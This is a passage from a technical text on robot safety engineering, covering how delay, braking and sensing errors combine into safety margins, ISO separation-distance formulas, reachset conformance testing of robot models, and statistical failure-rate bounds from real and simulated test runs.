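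Prediction and saturation interact in a similar way. Prediction relies on the robot carrying out the commands already sent. Suppose the robot is moving at 2 m/s and every command in the last quarter of a second was for 1 m/s. The predicted distance is 25 cm, but with brakes limited to 1.5 m/s², the robot covers 45 cm. The prediction has to include the braking limit to avoid this 20 cm error, which wouldn't show up in tests of the predictor in gentle driving or in a separate test of the brakes.

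Sensing error can grow with speed, for example because camera images blur or the sensor and computer clocks disagree. If the error is 5 cm at rest and grows by 5 cm for every m/s, the growing part has the same effect as 0.05 s of extra delay, and the speed limit at one metre falls to 1.05 m/s. An error bound from tests at walking pace doesn't apply if the resulting margin lets the robot go faster.

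A larger margin isn't always safer. A robot 60 cm wide has 15 cm to spare on each side of a 90 cm doorway. If the designer allows 5 cm for sensing error and 12 cm for tracking error, the robot has no permitted route through the doorway. A robot already in the doorway when the margin grows may have no permitted command.

### Worst cases and probabilities

Adding the worst cases assumes that every error reaches its limit at the same moment, in the harmful direction. Engineers often prefer to combine the standard deviations by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose the standard deviations from one stop to the next are 2 cm for the sensor error, 3 cm for the distance lost to delay and 6 cm for the braking distance. The combined standard deviation is √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7 cm. Allowing three standard deviations for each error and adding them gives a margin of 33 cm, while three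 combined standard deviations give 21 cm.

The smaller figure is valid only if the errors are independent. If they also follow a normal distribution, the total exceeds 21 cm in about one stop in 740. If they rise and fall together, the standard deviations add up to 11 cm and the total exceeds 21 cm in about one stop in 36. Errors in a robot can easily share a cause. For example, a low battery weakens the brakes and slows the motors, and a wet floor reduces grip while its reflections interfere with the laser.

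Even if the errors are independent, only the varying part of each one belongs under the square root. The designer has to add a constant error, such as the sensor's 5 cm, in full. Treating the errors as normally distributed is a further assumption, and it matters most for the rare large errors that cause collisions.

A third method adds bounds that may each fail occasionally, and it needs neither assumption. If each of three bounds fails in at most one run in 1,000, the total error exceeds their sum in at most three runs in 1,000, however the errors depend on one another. The margin is as large as in worst-case addition, but the bounds can come from test data, for instance by conformal prediction.

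### The separation distance for industrial robots

Factory safety rules already combine errors by addition. Under speed and separation monitoring, a robot slows down or stops so that it is at rest before a person can reach it. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, from 2016, defines the distance this requires. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the formula as

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

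| Term | What it covers | In the wall example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's movement while the robot reacts and stops | Zero |
| S_r | The robot's movement before it begins to brake | v(T + τ) |
| S_s | The robot's movement while braking | v²/(2a) |
| C | How far a body part can get into the sensing field before the sensor detects it | No equivalent |
| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's position | The 5 cm sensor error |
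| Z_r | Uncertainty in the robot's own position | Part of the same 5 cm |

*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) takes a version with constant braking and solves it for the permitted speed. The result is the wall formula if the person stands still. If the person instead walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the standard's default, the wall robot's limit at one metre falls from 1.10 to 0.09 m/s. The robot would need a distance of almost three metres to keep moving at 1.10 m/s.

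The result is only as accurate as the stopping data. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives the example of an arm that moves at up to 5 m/s, reacts in 4 ms and stops in 100 ms over 50 mm. The distance comes to 0.236 m, before any allowance for C and Z_d. But an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 100 ms travels 250 mm rather than 50 mm, which would raise the total to about 0.44 m. The 50 mm stopping distance probably applies to a lower speed.

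*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formulas for this distance moved into a binding annex in the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the standard for installing industrial robots. The standard does not cover places open to the public or the hazards of a robot's travel on a mobile platform (ISO, 2025), so it does not apply to a delivery robot among pedestrians.

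A related standard, ISO 13855, tells engineers where to put safeguards such as light curtains, which stop a machine when someone breaks a beam. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, the 2024 edition uses

S = K × T + D_DS + Z

K is the speed of approach, 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a reaching arm. T is the time from detection until the machine is safe. D_DS covers how far a person can reach past the safeguard before it reacts. It is the largest of the possible reaching allowances, not their sum, which makes sense if they describe alternative ways of reaching the same hazard. Z covers factors such as measurement error and fading brakes.

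An engineer who measures T takes the highest of ten values. If all the stops take place under the same conditions, the next one still has up to one chance in eleven of taking longer than those ten, so the measurement alone isn't a worst case. The approach speeds are assumptions too: ISO (2024) leaves out people who run, jump or fall. If the required distance doesn't fit the workplace, the standard calls for a change to the design. It doesn't let the engineer shorten the distance until it fits. (ISO 10218-2 still refers to the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, and ISO states that only the cited edition of a dated reference applies.)

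The 2024 edition adds a term for machines that move towards the person. Pilz's version of this term includes the extra distance the machine covers by accelerating before its controls respond, but not the extra braking distance from the higher speed. The omitted distance would account for most of the 46 cm in the accelerating-robot example, so an engineer should check the term against the standard itself.

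*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies the older formula, S = K × T + C, to a humanoid behind a light curtain. The robot's stopping time depends on its balance controller and where it is in its stride, and it can walk towards the curtain while a person approaches from the other side. The study limits the robot's route and speed and uses the longest measured stopping time. It calls the result a bounded value, not a certified separation, which is a fair description of any margin based on measured maxima.

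Adding worst-case errors together greatly reduces a robot's productive time. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, simulated an arm that shares its workspace with a person. Under the standard speed rule, the arm averaged 15 per cent of its planned speed and completed 41 laps in 15,000 seconds. With a barrier function that predicts the closest approach from the person's measured acceleration, it completed 994 laps but strayed far from its path. A second version kept the arm closer to its path by slowing its motion along it.

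Parma and colleagues' prediction assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant while the robot stops. They allow for the resulting error with a single minimum distance of 25 cm, which they call C. In ISO/TS 15066, C means only the reach into the sensing field, so two designs with the same C may allow for quite different errors. Methods based on reachable sets don't need a fixed margin of this kind. Thumm and colleagues say that these methods let a robot keep working with a person about 20 cm away, provided it measures the person's position continuously.

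### Ten trials with a 5 cm buffer

Mobile robots often use a single safety allowance that isn't broken down by source of error. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, October 2026) reports ten trials in which one or two pedestrians deliberately crossed a delivery robot's path. The robot avoided a collision in all ten. Its barrier function was a neural network trained on an ideal unicycle model, with the radii of the robot and the pedestrians set 5 cm larger than their real values. In the run plotted in the dissertation, the barrier value still went slightly below zero while the pedestrians passed.

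The barrier value could fall below zero without contact because the network's design keeps it from exceeding the gap between the enlarged outlines. If the value falls to −3 cm, the enlarged outlines overlap by at most 3 cm, so a 5 cm buffer leaves at least 2 cm between the real outlines. This reasoning relies on the robot's estimates of where the pedestrians are, so a large enough perception error could cause a collision even at the same barrier values.

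The dip may also be partly an artefact of how the filter handles several pedestrians. It merges their barrier values into one that is lower than the smallest of them. With the setting from Derajić's simulated pedestrian crowds, two equally close pedestrians give a combined value 17 cm lower than either pedestrian's own, a difference more than three times the buffer. If the ten trials used the same setting, a slightly negative value might come from the merging rather than a real intrusion.

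The possible causes Derajić lists are slipping wheels, the response of the robot's speed controller, noisy and late estimates of the pedestrians' positions, and commands held between updates. The buffer also has to cover the network's own errors. In simulation, 0.16 per cent of the states the network classed as safe led to a violation, even with an exact model.

An earlier paper on the same trials, *VertexCBF* (2026), rules out one more cause of the negative values. It argues that the optimisation always had a solution, because the filter included a slack variable. But the robot may still have had no available command that met the unrelaxed barrier condition, and only a record of the slack would show whether it had one.

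This account does not derive the 5 cm buffer from separate error bounds, and the buffer is small for everything it has to cover. A robot at 1 m/s and a pedestrian at 1.2 m/s, the top speeds in Derajić's simulated crowds, close a 5 cm gap in 23 milliseconds when moving directly toward each other. The perception delay alone could use up the buffer unless the software corrects for it.

The dissertation does derive a condition on detection range by combining separate terms. The range must exceed the sum of the collision radius, the distance the unsafe region extends beyond it, and the distance the robot and pedestrian can close between updates. The simulated robot detected pedestrians at 3.3 m and had a collision radius of 0.8 m. With an update every 0.1 s, it met the condition only if the unsafe region extended less than 2.28 m beyond that radius. Derajić describes a region that extends several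 metres ahead of the robot when a pedestrian approaches head-on, and names late detection as a possible cause of the simulated collisions. Because the condition has separate terms, a designer can see that a longer detection range or a lower speed would help.

A single buffer gives no such guidance. The trials support using 5 cm only on that robot, at those speeds and with that perception system, and ten successes can't establish a low collision rate even there. For a robot moving one and a half times as fast, the distance lost to a fixed delay grows by half, the braking distance more than doubles and a constant sensor error stays the same. Without knowing how much of the 5 cm each error used, nobody can work out the new buffer.

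## Checking the model against recorded robot behaviour

The margins in the previous sections depend on separate limits for delay, braking, sensing error and so on. If one limit is too low, or the designer has overlooked an error, the margin is too small, and testing each error separately may not reveal this. Engineers can test the whole model by recording the robot in operation and checking whether the model, within its stated error limits, could have produced each recording.

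### Reachable sets and conformance

A test case consists of a planned starting state and a planned sequence of commands. The model's output at each moment, such as the distance to the wall, also depends on disturbances and measurement errors, which may take any values within their limits. The reachable set for a given moment contains every output the model can produce at that moment. For the wall robot, this set is an interval of distances.

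Reachset conformance requires the model's reachable set to contain everything the real robot can do, in every test case and at every moment. *Reachset conformance testing of hybrid automata* (Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, 2016) gives the formal definition. *Reachset Conformance and Automatic Model Adaptation for Hybrid Systems* (Roehm, Rausch and Althoff, 2022) proves that conformance is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties, defined as lists of outputs that must never occur at given moments, from a model to the real system.

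Conformance is sufficient for a safety guarantee to transfer because the model can produce every output the robot can. If the model's reachable set contains no forbidden output, the robot can't produce one either. Conformance is necessary because, if the robot can produce an output that the model can't, a designer could forbid exactly that output. The model would then pass the safety check even though the robot could fail. A non-conformant model therefore gives a false guarantee for some choice of forbidden outputs, though not necessarily for the one that matters. For example, a model that leaves out only the robot's shortest stops doesn't conform, but it still shows correctly whether the robot can hit a wall ahead.

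### Five recorded stops

Suppose an engineer drives the wall robot at a steady speed v, sends a stop command and measures how far the robot travels from that moment. The model's stopping distance, from the previous section, is 0.5v + v²/3, assuming half a second of combined delay and lag and braking at 1.5 m/s².

| Speed (m/s) | Model (cm) | Recorded (cm) | Deviation (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 42 | 45 | +3 |
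| 0.6 | 42 | 41 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 72 | 70 | −2 |
| 1.2 | 108 | 113 | +5 |
| 1.2 | 108 | 105 | −3 |

The average deviation is only 0.4 cm, which is very good by the usual standards of model fitting. But if the robot is moving at 1.2 m/s and the wall is 110 cm away when the stop command is sent, the model predicts a stop 2 cm short of the wall, while the robot in the fourth run hits it. Ordinary fitting minimises an average error, which puts no limit on the error in any single run. *Reachset Conformance of Forward Dynamic Models for the Formal Analysis of Robots* (Liu and Althoff, 2018) points out that this problem arises however accurate the model is, because real robots also have disturbances and sensor noise.

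The remedy is to add a disturbance to the model. The smallest interval that encloses all five deviations runs from −3 to +5 cm. With this interval, the model contains every recorded stop, and the robot needs at least 113 cm to stop from 1.2 m/s.

A single interval is crude, because an error in the delay matters more at high speed. The engineer can instead allow a timing error of up to r seconds and a fixed error of up to c centimetres, each in either direction. The model then covers a run at speed v if the deviation is no larger than 100vr + c. The two runs with the largest deviations require

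60r + c ≥ 3 and 120r + c ≥ 5

and any r and c that satisfy these also cover the other three runs. Many pairs do so. The engineer wants the pair with the smallest allowances, added up over the five runs, which come to 450r + 5c. The best choice is r = 1/30 of a second and c = 1 cm, with a total of 20 cm. A fixed error alone would need 25 cm in total, and a timing error alone 22.5 cm.

This calculation finds the smallest combination of errors that accounts for the recordings, but the true cause may be something else, such as uneven braking. The difference matters when the model is used to predict new runs. At 1.5 m/s, the model allows stopping distances between 144 and 156 cm. If the robot takes 158 cm to stop on a sixth run at that speed, the model does not conform.

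### Finding the smallest sets

The choice of r and c is a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the unknowns appear only multiplied by known numbers and added together. Computers can solve such problems with many thousands of unknowns. Lützow and Althoff (2026), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, turn the method into a general procedure:

1. Record the robot's outputs in a set of test cases.
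2. Choose a simple model, from physics or by ordinary fitting.
3. Add uncertainty to the starting state, the inputs and the measurements. Fix the shape of each uncertainty set but leave its size unknown.
4. Find the sizes that give the smallest reachable sets while still enclosing every recording.

The last step is a linear program if the model is linear. Each disturbance then changes each later output by a known factor, so the width of the reachable set is a weighted sum of the unknown sizes of the disturbance sets. To enclose a recording, the program must also find disturbances within their limits that produce each measured output, and these conditions are linear too. The sets are usually zonotopes, which are shapes made by adding line segments, such as boxes and some hexagons. The designer chooses the directions of the segments and the program finds their lengths. A poor choice of directions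 gives larger sets than necessary, or no solution.

For a nonlinear model, the program replaces the equations with a linear approximation around the planned motion, which introduces its own error. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) enlarges the model's uncertainty to cover that error, so that the nonlinear model also encloses the recordings. In some of the paper's models of a KUKA industrial arm, however, the enlargement grew without limit over several time steps because the friction term changes very steeply near zero speed.

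If masses or stiffnesses are also unknown, the problem is no longer linear. A second program must try different values and solve the linear programme for each. It may miss the best values, but a final linear programme still ensures that the model encloses the recordings. Tang and Althoff did this for their robot arms striking a board. They also found that giving contact force twice the weight in the total produced a tighter range for force and wider ranges for other outputs. Both models enclosed the recordings used to build them, so an engineer can use the one with the extra weight to check forces and the other to check positions.

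The size of a model's error bounds matters because a model with wide enough bounds will conform to any recording. Lützow and Althoff applied their procedure to EDGAR, an automated road vehicle, and obtained position errors of up to 2.82 m in one direction and 1.84 m in the other. They attribute these to large measurement uncertainty. If they are right, the vehicle may follow the model much more closely than the recordings suggest. But the linear programme can't determine where an error came from, and a designer who had to treat the full 2.82 m as possible movement could not prove that the vehicle stays in its lane.

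### A car brake on a test bench

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested the approach on a car's brake, whose friction varies with temperature, moisture and corrosion. They recorded eight stops from the equivalent of 100 km/h, each for 1.5 seconds. Some followed a hot running-in period, one had water sprayed on the disc during braking, and one used a disc that had been left to corrode.

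Ordinary fitting gave noticeably different parameters for different stops. Compared with models fitted to each stop separately, a single model fitted to six stops had about ten times the mean-square error in brake pressure and four times the error in torque. Covering every combination of temperature and surface categories would have required 96 separate models. With uncertainty sets added, one model enclosed all six stops and the two that Lützow and colleagues had held back.

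But the two held-back stops were an easy test. Both were dry throughout, and one differed from a stop in the other group only in its starting temperature. A harder test would have held back the wet stop, or the cold-start stop after hot running-in, whose fitted pressure response was far from the rest. Every stop also used the same constant pressure command, so the recordings don't cover gentle braking or a command that changes halfway. Lützow and colleagues say a useful statistical guarantee would need considerably more tests and more varied commands. By their formula, six tests and six unknown sizes guarantee an average coverage of only one in seven.

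A single model for all conditions also needs a reachable set wide enough for the worst of them, so a controller that relies on it brakes as cautiously when the disc is dry as when it is wet.

### Recordings held back for checking

By construction, the model encloses the recordings given to the program, so they are no evidence that it will enclose the next one. No number of recordings inside the reachable set can prove conformance, because the robot may still do something new, though a single recording outside the set refutes it. Althoff (2023), in *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023*, therefore describes transferring verification results to all previous observations, which is a narrower claim than transferring them to the robot. Testing the model on recordings held back from the program gives some indication of how well it encloses new behaviour.

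For EDGAR, Lützow and Althoff built the model from 84 test cases and checked it against 304 others.

| Scaling of the uncertainty sets | Model with known vehicle dimensions | Model with estimated dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| As identified | 98.9% of measurements inside | 93.6% |
| 1.2 times larger | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| 3 times larger | 100% | 100% |

These are percentages of individual measurements rather than complete tests. Each held-back test had ten time steps. If each step counts as one measurement, the 1.1 per cent outside the sets is about 33 of 3,040, which could come from as few as four tests or as many as 33. A safety proof fails if the robot leaves the reachable set even once, so the share of tests that stay inside at every step is more useful.

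The factor of 3 was enough for these 304 cases, but it needs testing on new data, because anyone who picks the factor after seeing the results has used the held-back data to build the model. Lützow and Althoff take the large factor as a sign of outliers and suggest that removing them would also lower the failure rate. Removing them is risky for a safety proof, because the model has to cover rare large deviations. An engineer should delete a recording only with independent evidence that the sensor, not the vehicle, was at fault.

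For the KUKA arm, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff used 200 half-second extracts and seven unknown sizes, and the resulting model covered about 98 per cent of new extracts. These came from the same 34 trajectories, so the result is good evidence for those motions but weaker evidence for others. The guarantee applies to the signals after smoothing, which can remove a short jolt that could still matter to a person standing next to the arm.

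To avoid such overlaps, an engineer can hold back whole runs or whole days of recording instead of random extracts. If the model is for a series of robots, the data used to identify it should exclude at least one robot. When a held-back recording falls outside the reachable set, which output left the set and when it left often suggest the cause. The engineer can then use that recording to identify the next version of the model, but needs new recordings to check that version.

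### Choosing what to record

The recordings should include the most demanding operation the designer intends to permit. Tang and Althoff's first model, for example, failed at a higher speed than any they had recorded. For the wall robot, the engineer should record stops from top speed on the most slippery permitted floor, with the same combination of heavy payload, hot motor and low battery as in the braking tests. A line on the floor can represent the wall.

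The commands need to vary as much as the conditions, because recordings of a robot moving at a steady speed do not show how it responds to a sudden change. Useful tests include a stop while the robot is still accelerating, several quick changes of command in a row, and runs with the safety filter active. Each demanding test needs several repetitions, because a single run captures only one possible combination of noise and disturbance.

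Deliberately hard tests help find large deviations but are poor for estimating how often they occur. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff note that any probability calculated from designed test cases applies to tests designed in the same way, not to ordinary operation. One solution is to build the model from demanding tests and hold back a random sample of ordinary operation, along with a few demanding tests, to check it.

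Conformance concerns measured outputs, so recordings from the robot's own sensor can't reveal a constant error in that sensor. Detecting such an error requires a separate, accurate instrument, such as a tape measure or a motion-capture system.

### Using the model in a proof

Verification software usually can't compute a reachable set exactly, so it computes a larger set guaranteed to contain it. Suppose the model's true range is 4 cm either side of the planned position, but the software used for the conformance check computes 6 cm. A recording in which the robot is 5 cm off then passes the check. If the team later proves safety with more precise software that computes 4 cm, the proof doesn't cover the recorded 5 cm deviation. Lützow and Althoff therefore require the verification software to be at least as conservative as the software used to establish conformance.

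Reachset conformance compares the robot and the model one moment at a time, so a conformant model may be unable to reproduce any recorded run from start to finish. For a simulated pendulum, the reachset-conformant model of Lützow and colleagues contained 99 per cent of new runs at every moment but could not reproduce any of them in full. Trace conformance is a stricter property that requires the model to reproduce whole recorded runs.

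The difference can matter when a controller reacts to earlier outputs, as a safety filter does. For example, a robot's position error might change unpredictably from step to step but never exceed 5 cm, while the model's error stays constant throughout each run, within the same 5 cm. The reachable sets are identical, so the model conforms. A controller that measures the error at one step and subtracts it at the next removes the error completely in the model, but on the robot the old correction and the new error can combine to give an error of up to 10 cm.

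In their work on the brake, Lützow and colleagues present a theorem that connecting conformant models in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop produces a conformant model. For feedback, the calculation has to let the returned output take any value in its reachable set at each step, whatever happened before. In the example this gives the correct 10 cm. The drawback of connecting separate models is a wider result. The predicted range of brake torque was wider when they joined a model of the hydraulics to a model of the friction than when they fitted one model to both parts together.

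### When the robot changes

Recordings may no longer match the robot if it has changed since they were made. Suppose wear or a heavier payload reduces the wall robot's braking from 1.5 to 1.2 m/s². From 1.2 m/s it then travels 12 cm further while braking, but the model from the five stops allows a deviation of only 5 cm at that speed. The model no longer covers the robot's behaviour, even though it still encloses all five recordings. Engineers can see which recordings still apply if they log the payload, temperature, battery charge and software version for each run.

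A software change can have the same effect. Lützow and colleagues doubled a gain in the brake's pressure controller and recorded one more stop. The pressure rose faster than before, and for part of the time between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds it was outside the old model's reachable set. They updated the model without repeating the earlier tests. They required the new uncertainty set to enclose the new recording and to contain the old set scaled by a factor λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 1 keeps the old limits in full, which suits a robot that hasn't changed, while at 0 the old data have no effect.

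They chose 0.99 because one new stop was too little data to justify discarding the rest. The update increased the allowance for torque measurements from 0.27 to 0.73, in the model's units. The new model encloses the new stop by construction, so only further stops with the new controller could test it. If an engineer must assess a change before new recordings exist, Lützow and colleagues recommend enlarging the old set by a margin based on judgement or experience. This gives no statistical guarantee until new measurements replace the margin.

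## Estimating the chance of failure from test runs

Test runs can give an upper bound on how often a robot fails. Unlike the conformance checks in the previous section, calculating this bound requires no model of the robot. It assumes that the test runs are independent and that the robot will meet the same mix of conditions in use.

### What clean runs rule out

Suppose the wall robot hits the wall in a fraction p of its runs. The chance of N independent runs without a collision is then (1 − p)^N. If p is 1 per cent, the chance of 299 clean runs in a row is slightly less than 5 per cent. An engineer who has seen 299 clean runs can therefore rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a robot with a higher failure rate would pass this test less than 5 per cent of the time.

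The argument also works for measurements. Suppose the engineer records how far from the wall the robot stops. Take the distance that a fraction ε of all runs fall short of. (Here ε is a share of runs, not the filter setting or sensing error of earlier sections.) The chance that none of N runs falls short of it is (1 − ε)^N. If at least one does, the smallest recorded distance is a valid limit for at least 1 − ε of future runs. The worst observed result is therefore a valid limit for that share of runs with confidence

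1 − (1 − ε)^N

If the closest of 299 test stops was 4 cm from the wall, then with 95 per cent confidence, at least 99 per cent of future stops will be 4 cm or more from it. The conformal bounds for sensing error needed only 99 runs for 99 per cent because their probability is an average over possible sets of test runs, including unrepresentative ones.

| Clean runs | Failure rates ruled out with 95% confidence |
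|---|---|
| 4 | above 53% |
| 10 | above 26% |
| 29 | above 10% |
| 59 | above 5% |
| 299 | above 1% |
| 2,995 | above 0.1% |

The four clean approaches by the humanoid TOCABI belong in the first row, and the delivery robot's ten trials with pedestrians belong in the second. Both robots may be much safer than these limits suggest, but the runs alone can't show it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) say in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most studies test a robot's control program in only 20 to 40 trials. Even if every trial succeeds, 20 trials rule out only failure rates above 14 per cent, and 40 trials rule out only those above 7 per cent.

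One collision in 299 runs raises the limit from 1 to 1.6 per cent. A test that allows one failure needs 473 runs to support a limit of 1 per cent. Even a 1 per cent chance of failure may be far too high in use. At that rate, a robot that approaches obstacles 50 times a day would hit something every other day on average. At 0.1 per cent, it would do so every 20 days.

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, trace the bound to statistical work from 1945. Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, derive it for robots and emphasise that the required number of runs does not depend on how complicated the robot is. They simulated three wheeled robots that had to reach their goals while staying 15 cm apart, and scored each run by how well it met both requirements.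 From 500 runs, they calculated with 99.9999 per cent confidence that at most 2.75 per cent of future runs would score below the worst one seen. Of 20,000 further runs, 0.13 per cent scored below it. They repeated the procedure 50 times with three robots and 50 times with six, and the share never exceeded 1.5 per cent.

The bound applies to complicated robots because it depends only on the results of the test runs. It therefore does not show where the remaining failures occur. A robot could meet a limit of 1 per cent and still crash every time at one doorway in a hundred.

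### Measuring the gap between simulator and robot

Hundreds of runs take little effort in a simulator, but the resulting limit applies to the simulator. Vincent and colleagues state that applying it to the robot requires the simulator to represent the robot's random behaviour exactly. Akella and Ames (2022), in *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems*, found a mismatch when they tested the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech with small wheeled robots and a matching simulator. The simulated robots kept their distance in essentially all of 50,000 runs. On the real robots, the barrier value fell below zero in one of the first 100 runs, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 4.7 per cent.

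Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, propose measuring the difference between the simulator and the robot, then including it in the simulation. Their reduced model is the unicycle, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Send the robot to a random position, give it a random command and compare its actual movement over one time step with the model's prediction. Repeat this many times and keep the largest difference, the gap.
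2. Add a random disturbance of up to that size to every step of the simulation.
3. Run the controller in many random simulated scenarios, and change it until it passes.
4. Try the finished controller on the real robot.

The procedure was applied to the Robotarium and a four-legged robot. Both had to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles, and the Robotarium tests also included three moving obstacles.

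| | Robotarium | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements used for the gap | 600 | 100 |
| Share of steps within the gap, at 95% confidence | at least 99.5% | at least 97% |
| Share of simulated runs at least as good as the worst tested, at 95% confidence | at least 99% | at least 99% |
| Real runs, all successful | 40 | 10 |
| Failure rates that the real runs alone rule out | above 7% | above 26% |

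The 99 per cent figure comes from 300 simulated runs according to one of their descriptions and 500 according to another, and either number is enough to support it. But the figure applies only to the altered simulator, and the inference from there to the robot is weaker than it looks, because the gap covers single steps and a simulated run has up to 200 of them. If 0.5 per cent of steps can fall outside the gap, a 200-step run could include about one such step, and a run of the four-legged robot could include six.

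The simulator also draws a new disturbance at every step, so the disturbances largely cancel out. Suppose the wall robot's movement can be wrong by up to 1 cm per step. After 100 steps, the total error has a standard deviation of about 6 cm if the error is random each time, but it is a metre if the robot always goes 1 cm too far. The measured gap is the same in both cases, but the simulation represents only the first. A worst-case calculation with reachable sets would cover both.

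On the Robotarium, the size of the gap may have compensated for this, because a controller that copes with a large simulated disturbance has a wide margin for error. The gap was 0.198, in a unit that mixes metres and radians. In one step, the model can move at most 7 mm and turn at most 0.10 radians, so the simulated disturbance could be larger than any commanded movement.

The gap also varies by environment, as the same three researchers found for a four-legged robot and its simulator in an earlier paper, *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022). A team that measures the gap on a laboratory floor has to measure it again for a different surface.

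### A gap that depends on the state and the command

A single number has to cover the state and command for which the model is least accurate, so it is too cautious everywhere else. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, replace it with a function γ(x, u) of the state x and the command u. Their function compares a simple model with a detailed simulator that includes random noise:

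|average next state in the simulator − next state in the simple model| ≤ γ(x, u)

To find γ, the method takes closely spaced sample points across the range of states. For each point and each possible command, it runs the simulator for one step many times, averages the results and compares the average with the simple model's prediction. An optimisation program then finds the smallest function of a chosen form, such as a polynomial, that lies above all the differences. The method enlarges this function to allow for states between the sample points and errors in the averages. A controller designed to tolerate disturbances of size γ in the simple model should then work, on average, in the simulator.

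The tests covered two simulated systems. The first was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target among obstacles in the Gazebo simulator. An earlier version of the method, *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024), treated the simulator as free of random noise, and its controller collided in 44 of 1,000 runs. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The second system was a pendulum in the PyBullet simulator that had to stay within limits on its angle and speed. The old controller broke those limits, while the average of 1,000 runs with the new controller stayed within them.

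The stated guarantees are 95.95 per cent for the TurtleBot and 93.8 per cent for the pendulum, but they apply only to the average next state. If a robot stops 5 cm from a wall on average, but its stopping point varies by 8 cm either way, some runs hit the wall. The proof also establishes the probability for only one state and command at a time, while a run passes through many. The collision count is arguably better evidence than the theorem. With no collisions in 1,000 runs, we can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent, though only in the Gazebo simulator and from the one starting position used.

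Some of the published TurtleBot numbers need checking. With the variances given in the paper, the formula for the guarantee yields about 57 per cent, not the published 95.95 per cent. The gap in position is about 11 cm for a 0.01-second step, during which the robot can move at most 1 cm. No controller could withstand an error of that size in the worst direction at every step. The gap is also almost the same for every state and command, so in this example a single number would work almost as well as the function.

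None of this involves a physical robot. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the detailed simulator is close to reality, and leave it to future work to measure how much the two differ using real data.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Badithela and colleagues use simulation to reduce the number of real trials without assuming that the simulator is accurate. Their method, SureSim, repeats each real trial in simulation with the same kind of object in the same position, and adds many simulation-only trials. The estimate is the average simulated score plus the average difference between real and simulated scores in the paired trials. If the simulated scores average 0.80 and the real scores in the pairs are on average 0.10 lower than the simulated ones, the estimate is 0.70. The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid however poor the simulator is.

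In the main experiment, a robot arm that had learned to put a toy tomato on a plate was tested on the same task with other objects. The 90 per cent confidence interval for its average score was 0.16 wide using 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations, and 0.187 wide using the real trials alone. The paper reports that matching the narrower interval without simulation would have taken over 25 per cent more real testing. Each of the 60 trials was an average of five attempts, so the robot still made 300 attempts.

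The benefit depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72 in that experiment. With a different control program and a correlation of 0.59, the saving was just over 20 per cent. In a third test the correlation was about zero, and simulation didn't help. More simulations can't remove this limit, because the uncertainty in the correction comes from the real trials.

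SureSim is better suited to estimating average performance than the chance of rare accidents. If the robot fails in 1 per cent of trials, 60 pairs will contain a failure less than half the time, so there will usually be no real failures to compare with the simulator's results. The theory also requires the extra simulated objects to come from the same population as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues took the simulated objects from a separate library and removed those with no real counterpart.

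*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators differently, building on the estimates in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026). To test whether the failure rate could be 10 per cent, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each real run at odds that would be fair if the rate were 10 per cent. If it is, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. So if the gambler reaches 20 dollars, the engineer can rule out a 10 per cent failure rate with 95 per cent confidence.

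A gambler who stakes everything on success multiplies the money by 1/0.9 with each clean run and passes 20 dollars after 29, the same number as in the table of clean runs. But a single failure then loses everything, whereas a gambler who stakes less keeps some money. The simulators help to decide how much to stake. If they lead to a poor choice, the interval is wider but still valid, because only real runs settle the bets. In tests that included a walking humanoid and a four-legged robot hit by a pendulum, the intervals were on average about 52 per cent narrower than those from the comparison methods. With 30 real runs or fewer, they were about 32 per cent narrower.

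### Runs that are not independent

All of these calculations go wrong if the engineer counts the samples incorrectly. Akella and Ames counted every time step as a sample, so 100 simulated runs of 100 steps became 10,000 samples and gave an upper limit of 0.14 per cent on the chance of failure, at 99.9999 per cent confidence. But neighbouring steps, like neighbouring camera images, are not independent. Counting runs instead of steps raises the limit to 13 per cent at the same confidence. Their 50,000 further runs showed that the simulated robots were much safer than that, but a team testing hardware can rarely make such a check. For a real four-legged robot, they reported a limit of 0.19 per cent from 50 runs, or 12.5 minutes of data, whereas counting runs gives a limit of 24 per cent.

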